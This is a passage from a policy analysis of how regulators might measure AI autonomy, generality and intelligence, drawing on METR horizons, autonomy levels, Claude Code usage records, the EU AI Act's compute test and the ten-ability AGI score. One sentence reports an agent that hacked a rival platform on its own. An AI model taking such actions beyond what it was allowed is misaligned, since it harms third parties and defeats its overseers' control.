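Results from real workplaces are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents completed 46% of the internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

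Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two kinds of evidence at 80% success. METR's chart gives about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, while company data give about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the job. An expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as longer on METR's scale. This does not explain the whole gap, which Naam puts at more than thirtyfold when comparing the companies' figures with horizons projected for current models. The companies' staff also chose which tasks to give the agents, and may have handed over harder ones as the models improved. It is not obvious which figures a regulator should use, since METR's is closer to what a model can do under good conditions and the companies'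 are closer to what users get.

### Levels based on the user's role

Other researchers classify autonomy by the human's role rather than the agent's skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. Its five levels are named after the user's role at each level.

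| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only for risky actions or when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can switch the agent off |

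Feng, McDonald and Zhang's paper is a conceptual framework and reports no experiment. Its main claim is that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. For example, a developer can put a very capable model in a level 1 product, or run a much less capable one at level 5, where it can cause problems. The paper proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and its surroundings.

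They also suggest getting the number through an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester gives the agent progressively more help from a user and records the least involvement it needs to reach a set level of accuracy. A regulator could learn from this how much human help the agent needs to succeed, which METR's test can't measure. Skill still affects the result, because a weaker agent needs more help.

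The levels are easy to understand, and a judge could apply them to most products. But a user can hold a role in name only. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that people who are meant to make the final decision may come to rubber-stamp whatever the AI suggests. An approver who clicks "yes" four hundred times a day is close to being an observer, but the product is still classified at the approver level.

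### Reading the agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Peter Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose assessing an agent's autonomy by reading the code of its scaffold, the software around the model, without running it. Running a powerful agent to test its autonomy costs money for computing and carries some risk. The scaffold's code shows which tools the agent can use and when it must wait for a person. Cihon and colleagues score the code on impact, meaning what the agent can do to its environment, and oversight, meaning how far people can follow and control the agent.

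They tried the method on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, and on a selection of applications made with it. AutoGen suits this kind of inspection because some of the relevant choices are explicit settings that an inspector can check in minutes. One setting determines whether an agent asks for human input at every turn, only when it is about to finish, or never. Another determines whether the code it writes runs inside a sealed container or directly on the user's machine.

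Inspecting an agent's code takes the fewest resources of these methods and comes closest to providing a clear rule. However, it has been demonstrated on one framework, and it works only when evaluators can get the code and the code determines how autonomous the agent is. A scaffold may contain an approval step that any user can switch off. It may also give the agent a general tool, such as a command line, in which case the list of tools reveals little about what the agent can do. The code also doesn't show whether the model is capable enough to make progress on a task, so an agent that can accomplish almost nothing still scores as highly autonomous if it has every permission.

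### Records of actual use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines use after release, based on records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from other businesses' use of its models. For Claude Code, the company measured how long the agent worked between a user's request and its next stop. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

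The increase stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Either growing trust or more ambitious requests could produce the same pattern.

New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. Whether experienced users appear to supervise more or less than beginners therefore depends on whether a regulator counts interruptions or approvals. Claude Code also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more than twice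 as often as people interrupted it.

Similar figures from OpenAI suggest that human supervision can be very limited. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher spent about $2,400 a day on agents in October. Agents' working time had grown elevenfold to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, or nearly 46 hours. Nobody can follow that much work in a day, whatever the approval settings are. Over two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

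Usage records are the only direct evidence of how independently agents act, but they come from the companies that sell the agents and exist only after release. They also don't separate an agent's autonomy from the task it was given, since a 45-minute run may be one difficult repair or a series of easy ones.

### Goals, means and permission

These methods disagree partly because "autonomy" can mean different things. Reed and colleagues, lawyers who write about regulation, distinguish goal autonomy, the ability to choose what to aim for, from solution autonomy, the ability to choose how to reach a goal set by a person. In their account, today's agents have only solution autonomy.

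Aguirre's criterion concerns oversight of actions, so solution autonomy is enough to meet it. That is probably the right choice for a safety rule, because a company could otherwise argue that no agent is autonomous as long as a human typed the first instruction. The distinction between goals and means also depends on how the request is worded. An agent told to "book the 9.15 to Leeds" has very little to decide, while one told to "grow the business" has to choose nearly all the goals that matter. Agents may also choose means their users would never have accepted. Reed and colleagues cite a news report from July 2026 in which OpenAI said one of its agents had hacked a rival platform by itself.

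Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of outside constraints, and positive freedom, the capacity to pursue one's goals without assistance. For an AI agent, positive freedom is what it can do alone, and negative freedom is what its operator allows. METR's time horizon measures capacity, at least for software tasks, while classifications based on the user's role or the scaffold's code mostly describe permission. Anthropic's usage records show what agents did when they had both and someone gave them work. An agent needs both to accomplish much alone, and it can score high on one and nearly zero on the other.

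### One model in three products

Suppose a company has a model with a METR horizon of 20 hours and sells it in three forms. The chatbot answers questions and has no tools. The supervised coding agent edits files freely but asks a person before running any command that could do damage. The unattended agent has internet access, works through a queue of jobs overnight, and leaves a report in the morning. The usage figures below are invented but plausible.

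| Method | Chatbot | Supervised coding agent | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| User's role | Operator (level 1) | Approver (level 4) | Observer (level 5) |
| Code inspection | Low impact, close oversight | Moderate impact, approval built in | High impact, little oversight |
| Usage records | Seconds per reply | Minutes between stops, regular approvals | Hours between stops, almost no interventions |

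The time horizon is the same in every column because METR tests the model in a scaffold that METR chooses, which may differ from the one in the product. If METR tested the chatbot exactly as sold, the same model would fail almost every task because it couldn't open a file, and its time horizon would drop to nearly zero.

Suppose a customer of the supervised agent turns off its questions. The user becomes an observer, which moves the product from level 4 to level 5, and the runs get longer. The company has released nothing new, and an inspector who reads the code would find the same program, with one setting changed on a machine the company may never see.

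### What a regulator can test before release

Autonomy in Aguirre's sense is therefore a property of the deployment. The model and its scaffold limit how autonomous the agent can be, and the product's design makes some uses easier than others, but the person running the agent decides how much autonomy to give it within that limit. A rule that applies before release can govern only the limit and the design.

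Aguirre's wording covers any system that somebody can "easily" make autonomous, so a regulator could test a new model with the best available scaffold and no human help, and treat the result as the autonomy of every product built on it. This is prudent, and a developer couldn't avoid it by selling the model as a chatbot. But it would put a chatbot and an agent that runs overnight in the same tier if both used the same model, and the result would mostly reflect how good the model is at long tasks.

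A developer could extrapolate METR's trend to meet the duties that the licensing scheme imposes before training. If the best horizon is 27 hours now and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 86 hours in six months. A METR author calls speculation about the effects of much longer horizons "fraught", partly because month-long human projects usually involve working with other people and METR's tasks don't.

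The alternative is for developers to report what their models can do alone, and for whoever builds or runs an agent to answer for its permissions and supervision. Reed and colleagues give a good reason for dividing the duties this way: developers know how their models fail but not how people will use them, while users know how they will use the models but often not how they fail. The rule would certify a maximum level of autonomy for the agent and require records showing that the operator kept to it. Someone would have to check those records after the agent is in use, and a developer could no longer apply Aguirre's three-part definition to a model alone.

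## Measuring generality: the European Union's test for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places special duties on any company that supplies a "general-purpose AI model", so a company's legal duties already depend partly on how general its model is. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive body, decides whether a model is general-purpose.

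The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototypes before release. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model a company runs only internally can still count as being on the market if the internal process is essential to something the company sells. Aguirre's tiers leave open whether models used only internally count.

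A supplier's basic duties are to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties, such as safety evaluations and incident reports, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

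### Training compute and the kind of output

The Act doesn't quantify "significant" or "wide", so the guidelines add an indicative test. The model's training must have used more than 10²³ FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or speech) or generate images or video from a written description.

The compute figure comes from a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (weights) and were trained on a large amount of data. A common approximation for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a billion-parameter model, 10²³ FLOP corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens. Training the same model on two trillion tokens would use only 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the recital arguably covers that model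 too because two trillion tokens is still an enormous amount of text.

According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP and then raised it to 10²³. It explained that its original examples below 10²³ FLOP were research models from universities and non-profits, which the Act wasn't meant to cover. That is a sensible reason for a regulator, but it concerns who should bear the duties and has little to do with how general the models were. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports.

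The test includes a condition on output because a model that produces language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission considers that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. A model that passes the test is still exempt if it lacks significant generality, and a model that fails it is still covered if it is general.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Passes the indicative test? | General-purpose in the end? |
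|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does little else |
| Songs with lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does little else |
| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No, if it does little else |
| Weather modelling | 10²⁴ | No | No, if it does little else |

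The chess and weather models show that compute alone doesn't indicate how general a model is, so the test relies mostly on the type of output. The transcription model shows that output type isn't enough either. The company is then left to judge whether its model can do "a narrow set of tasks" or a wide one, which is the question it needed the test to answer.

The examples are also easy ones, because in each case the developer trained the model for one obvious job. A large model that writes only computer code would be harder to classify. The guidelines count code as text, so the model would pass the indicative test, and its developer would have to argue that writing software is a narrow set of tasks. But customers could use the model to build a game, a tax calculator and a climate simulation, which might count as a wide range of tasks.

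Under Aguirre's criteria for strong generality, the game-playing program MuZero is general and image generators are not. The EU's indicative test gives the opposite results, counting image generators trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose and excluding game-playing programs.

The EU kept its definition of a general-purpose model in the first big revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the definition and gives 10²³ FLOP as the current threshold. But as developers learn to train capable models with less compute, a growing number of general models will fall below that threshold, and the Act will cover them only through its exception for unusually general small models.

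### Why the Commission didn't count tasks

The European Commission decided that it was not feasible to test a model's generality by listing tasks and counting how many it can do, given how many abilities and uses these models have. Nobody has an agreed list of tasks or a rule for when two tasks are distinct. Translating from English into French and from English into German could be two tasks, one task called translation, or a small part of one called writing. The count would therefore depend on who described the tasks, since a developer who wanted a model to look narrow would describe them as broadly as possible, and a regulator who wanted it to look general would divide them as finely as possible.

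Researchers disagree about what a measure of generality should count. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) found eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of goals, the variety of input and output data, and success on data the model never saw in training. The paper also distinguishes systems that people can train for any task from systems that can already do many tasks. MuZero is hard to classify because "general" can mean either.

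Training compute avoids these problems. It combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is also the only measure discussed so far that could support Aguirre's duties before training without a forecast of the model's abilities. But the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and says it may use benchmarks in future.

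### California's three conditions

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, defines generality by three conditions together. A "foundation model" must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The law's main duties apply to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.

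Only the last of the three conditions resembles the EU's definition. The first concerns the training data and the second the developer's intentions, which may have little to do with the result, as GPT-4's unplanned abilities showed. Suppose a company trained a model only on code and mathematical proofs and found that it could also draft contracts and plan a marketing campaign. The EU's definition depends on what a model can do, so it would probably cover this one. In California, the company could escape the law just by showing that its data set wasn't broad.

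This may not matter much in practice, because a company that uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model usually wants it to be general and trains it on almost everything available. But then the compute threshold decides nearly every case, and the three conditions add very little. Developers can now train frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and these models don't meet SB 53's definition of a frontier model, however general they are.

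### A direct test of four abilities

The EU has also looked for a way to measure generality directly. Its Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, commissioned a study from Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They replaced the endless list of tasks with a short list of mental abilities that many tasks share. Starting from 14 abilities that earlier researchers had adapted from the psychology of human intelligence, they chose four as most relevant:

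- attention and search
- understanding and expressing ideas
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They acknowledge that a different selection might be defensible.

The test uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model uses written scoring guides to rate how much of each ability every question demands. A question might need very little searching but a lot of arithmetic. To find a model's level in reasoning, the evaluators take the questions at each level of reasoning demand, discard any that demand a higher level of another ability, and calculate the model's success rate on the rest. The model's level is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, the same convention that METR uses for time horizons.

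Evaluators then have to decide from the separate levels whether a model counts as general-purpose. They could average the levels and set a threshold, or require a pass in, say, three of the four abilities. Burden and colleagues tried various rules on 15 models and found that the kind of average hardly mattered, because most models had fairly even levels across the abilities. The threshold mattered a great deal. By the averages they report, eight of the 15 models count as general-purpose at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0, and only OpenAI's o1 at 4.5.

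The threshold of 4.0 is meant to capture models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. Yet in the paper's own table, GPT-4o scores only 3.90. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B also misses the threshold, with 3.73, while a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters passes with 4.13. The small model probably passes because it is better at difficult reasoning, which raises its average, and not because it has a wider range of uses than GPT-4o. A model that could do a bit of everything but nothing difficult would score low, so the test measures intelligence along with generality.

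The EU's two approaches can contradict each other. A model with 405 billion parameters passes 10²³ FLOP after training on about 41 billion tokens, so LLaMA-3.1-405B easily counts as general-purpose on compute, but it fails the direct test at 4.0. Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to the authorities and advise them to review it regularly. They also want to calibrate the scale against people, so that level 3 would mean a question that one person in 1,000 can answer. This quickly becomes impractical, because evaluators would have to test about 100,000 people to confirm that a question is at level 5. They therefore suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts for the hard ones.

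### Five grades and a self-driving car

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality in words. Their scale has five grades above zero, and they assign four systems to it.

| Grade | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure | Waymo's self-driving car |
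| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

A judge could use the bottom of this scale without expert help. The top is much harder, because the difference between G.3 and G.4 depends on whether a system has mastered most domains, and judging that again requires a list of domains. G.3 is also very broad, covering both a 2022 chatbot and a 2024 model that could operate a computer. The step from G.3 to G.4 is probably the one that matters for a rule about AGI, and two experts with different lists could put GPT-6 Astra on either side of it.

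Waymo's car is in G.2 because it handles the set of tasks involved in driving and navigation. When people drive, they also use knowledge that has little to do with cars. They know that a child may be running after a ball that rolls into the road, that a police officer's wave overrides a red light, and that a handwritten sign reading "bridge out" should be believed. A car might need much of the same knowledge to drive safely everywhere, or it might manage with learned reactions to enough situations. Waymo's cars can ask people for help in unusual cases, which suggests that humans still provide some of the necessary breadth.

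A regulator has to decide whether generality means the range of jobs a system does or the range of knowledge it uses to do them. Suppose two companies make self-driving cars that drive equally well. One trains a network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. The other takes a large language model, because it already contains knowledge about children, police officers and signs, and trains it further to drive. The first network doesn't meet the EU's indicative test for a general-purpose model, however much compute its training took, because it doesn't produce language, images or video. The second car may well contain a general-purpose model, and according to the European Commission, building such a model into a product doesn't exempt the model.

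Burden and colleagues mention that a developer might use cryptography to lock a general model into one device, such as a robot. This would narrow the model's uses, but anyone who removed the lock would have a general model again.

### Separating generality from capability

The tests so far tend to give higher marks for generality to systems that are only more capable. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to separate generality from capability. Under its definition, a system is fully general if it can solve every problem up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. A specialist solves some hard problems but fails some easy ones.

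Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second quantity, M, gives more weight to success on harder problems:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Both integrals run from zero difficulty upwards. The spread S measures how far the system's successes are from forming one solid block at the easy end, and generality Γ is its reciprocal:

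S = √(2M − Ψ²)  and  Γ = 1/S

Four invented systems show how the formula works.

| System | What it solves | Ψ | M | S | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Half the problems at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | Everything up to difficulty 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| D | Everything up to 5, and half the problems from 5 to 10 | 7.5 | 31.25 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

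A and B are equally capable, but B might be a program that solves every numerical problem but no verbal ones. C is as general as A but much less capable. A law based on this metric would therefore need a separate minimum for capability, which fits Aguirre's definition well.

Experiments suggest that capability and generality can vary independently. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave maze puzzles to 496 people, the correlation between the two (using a version of the generality measure scaled from −1 to 1) was only 0.03. In a test of completing letter series, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 human participants. The programs solved some hard series that followed such progressions but failed easy ones that didn't. These results are some evidence against Aguirre's worry that increasing one property raises the others,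 though they come from people and simple programs, not large language models.

The metric also needs a measure of difficulty, and the result depends on which one the evaluator picks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. When they measured a flower's difficulty by how many of the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they measured it by how many questions a decision tree needs to identify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine. Both measures are reasonable. Choosing one is harder for a general model, because someone would have to decide which legal problem is as hard as a given proof. One candidate is human working time, which METR uses, but it would rate a long, routine form as harder than an ingenious proof that takes less time.

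A system's generality score can also fall when it gains abilities. System D can do everything A can and more, but its generality is only 0.4 while A's is infinite, because its extra abilities cover only half of the harder problems. If a model became superhuman at mathematics and stayed the same at everything else, its generality would fall, possibly below a legal threshold. A regulator using the metric would need an extra rule that a model doesn't lose its status as general when it improves.

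## Measuring intelligence: the ten-ability score of 2025

Under Aguirre's draft rules, a system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best, but the draft doesn't include a test for this. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to express a machine's intelligence as a single number. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Scores run from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

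### Ten abilities from human psychology

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Later psychologists studied these correlations with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. Their work led to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow this theory.

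Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from this theory and gave each one 10% of the score.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in advanced US school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
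| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Compare two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
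| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

Some of the tests are existing benchmarks with a pass mark. For instance, a model gets full marks for arithmetic if it solves more than 95% of a set of school word problems and still does well when testers rephrase them. Other tests come from clinical psychology, and for some abilities testers have only sample questions to imitate.

GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities, and GPT-5 only on long-term memory storage. In the memory tests, the model reads a story or learns a procedure, goes through 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and must then remember the story or procedure in a new session. Neither model could do this, because its weights stay fixed after training. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, consider this the only gap that needs a breakthrough. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50%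 chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028.

The zero for memory partly depends on the rules. Testers must switch off external tools, which arguably include a scaffold that saves notes between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. That makes sense for comparing a machine's mind with a person's, but a regulator has less reason to care whether an agent stores a stolen password in its weights or in a text file.

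The score also depends on who does the grading. Hendrycks and colleagues provide task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date. But they accept that different people may arrive at different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable, so the definition isn't operational. Their project website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a regulator who wanted a score for a newer model would probably have to produce it.

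### Whether human tests work on machines

Intelligence tests are useful for assessing people because the results predict much that the tests don't cover, such as success at school or work. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns against assuming the same for AI, whose abilities don't occur together in the same way as people's.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such bundles in the benchmark scores of 39 models. For the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, a single number per model accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 60% in people. Much of this could simply mean that newer models are better at everything, so Krakauer also compared models from the same period, using four benchmarks. The figure was 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 64% for those released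 after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that specialise in reasoning. The later group contained just four models, so the fall is only suggestive. If it is real, a high score in one ability now predicts the others less well than it used to.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. On-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts other abilities in people, but the team didn't assume the same of AI, so they gave every ability equal weight. Their score measures each ability directly and doesn't depend on the abilities being correlated.

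The ten-ability score needs each test to measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a 2026 paper on AI evaluation, argues that showing this requires separate evidence for each family of models. It cites a study that ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour in related tasks. The rankings didn't match, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Those questionnaires measure attitudes, so the result doesn't directly apply to tests of arithmetic or memory.

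Khoja and Hiscott describe a closer example from the reasoning tests. An engineer enlarged some visual logic puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse, though people would hardly notice the change. A psychologist would call these puzzles a test of reasoning, but they also partly tested the models' visual perception.

### Which people, which tasks and which performance

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes the AI of early 2026 as superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost everyone at others. A single score for such an uneven system depends on three choices, which GPT-5's results illustrate.

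The reasoning tests include Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a person finds the missing piece of a pattern. Testers used two private sets of these puzzles, each available in image and verbal formats, and averaged the results of the two sets. Each format was worth two points, with one point for reaching the human median and both for reaching the 90th percentile. GPT-5 got two of the four possible points. Khoja and Hiscott report that models do worse than most people on the image format but better than most people on the verbal format, so GPT-5 presumably earned both its points on the verbal format.

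| Choice | Option | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Which people (verbal puzzles) | Typical adult | Pass |
| | Top tenth of adults | Pass |
| | Best in the world | Unknown, since scoring stops at the 90th percentile |
| Which tasks | Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning | 90% |
| | All ten abilities | 57% |
| | The other six abilities | 35% |
| Which performance (same kind of puzzle) | Better format | At or above the 90th percentile |
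| | Worse format | Below the median |

Even within the ten-ability score, the human standard a model has to meet varies from test to test. For quickly listing ideas, a model only has to match the typical well-educated adult. Top marks in the school exams correspond to roughly the 80th percentile of the students who take them. On a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, a model needs 80% to pass, which is probably below the human average, since people average 88.9% on a subset of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that an overall score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything on the list, not somebody with a college degree. Many successful lawyers would fall short because they can't do undergraduate calculus or have forgotten their chemistry.

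A system could still reach 100% without expert knowledge of any profession, whereas both of Aguirre's thresholds for AGI require expert performance across many tasks. A regulator would therefore lower the standard by adopting the ten-ability score as the test of Aguirre's third property.

Changing the choice of tasks alone moves GPT-5's score from 35% to 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights for the ten abilities would be reasonable. A third of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from sight and hearing, which matter a great deal to a robot but very little to an agent that writes software. A deaf professor would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, but that would not be a sign of lower intelligence.

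Aguilera Briones gives the framework a high rating for breadth because psychologists had settled its structure before anyone saw how AI systems would perform. A developer therefore can't quietly drop the abilities its model lacks.

Whether a test measures a model's best or typical performance depends partly on the model's settings. GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, which automatically sets how long the model reasons. A slower mode would probably have raised its score on the hardest puzzles but lowered its score for speed. Testers who chose the best mode for each test would credit the model with strengths it doesn't show at the same time.

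Luck also affects whether a model succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 30% of attempts typically fails, but has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The best attempt matters most when a user can check the answers and discard the bad ones, as in designing a toxin, but patients seeking medical advice need the typical answer to be right. Aguilera Briones also notes that the definition leaves out the ability to act independently, but doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

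### Why intelligence is hard to separate from generality

Aguirre lists AlphaFold as strong in intelligence, but it would get about zero on the ten-ability score because it can't read a sentence or remember a face. A machine that was superhuman at mathematics and perfect at reading and writing, but had no other abilities, would get at most 20%. The score depends on breadth, and each ability counts only up to the level of a well-educated adult, so it measures generality at least as much as intelligence.

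Judging a system only on its best tasks, as Aguirre does for narrow systems, would avoid this problem, but then even a pocket calculator would count as highly intelligent. To exclude the calculator, a regulator has to require success on a wider range of tasks, so the test for intelligence starts to repeat the test for generality.

Some researchers see no problem in this. *AI Evaluation*, a 2014 survey, treats general intelligence as the ability that covers all cognitive tasks. The Musser article instead describes the level of intelligence as a second dimension, independent of generality. It also quotes Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas on why the two might rise together in language models. People can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics. In a language model, language is not so cleanly separated from other abilities, because predicting the next word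 well requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. Training the model to predict better therefore also widens what it can do.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has proposed distinguishing intelligence from skill. As Krakauer summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Intelligence would then be closer to the ability to pick up new skills quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of this kind, which measures whether a system finishes an unfamiliar game and how many actions it needs. This separates intelligence from accumulated knowledge, but learning new tasks is also one of Aguirre's criteria for strong generality, so intelligence and generality still overlap.

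### The Legg–Hutter formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the link between intelligence and breadth explicit in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses its actions.
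- μ is one environment, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
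- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that succeeds perfectly in the first and fails in the others would score 0.5. One that fails in the first and succeeds perfectly in the other two would score only 0.375, although it can handle twice as many environments. With the same weighting, an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.

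Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The weights are hard for a regulator to defend in any case, because the environments that matter most, such as a power grid or a hospital, are complex.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine whether those programs will ever stop. A researcher can keep improving the estimate by finding shorter programs, but can't know when it is final. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable"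 and a practical test as difficult to build. Any such test has to use a sample of environments and a particular programming language. K depends on the language, so two laboratories that chose different languages could rank the same agents differently.

The formula doesn't favour humans or require a comparison group. But it doesn't isolate intelligence in Aguirre's sense either, because an agent scores well only if it succeeds in many environments, which is generality, and chooses its own actions, which is close to autonomy.

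### How quickly a fixed test goes out of date

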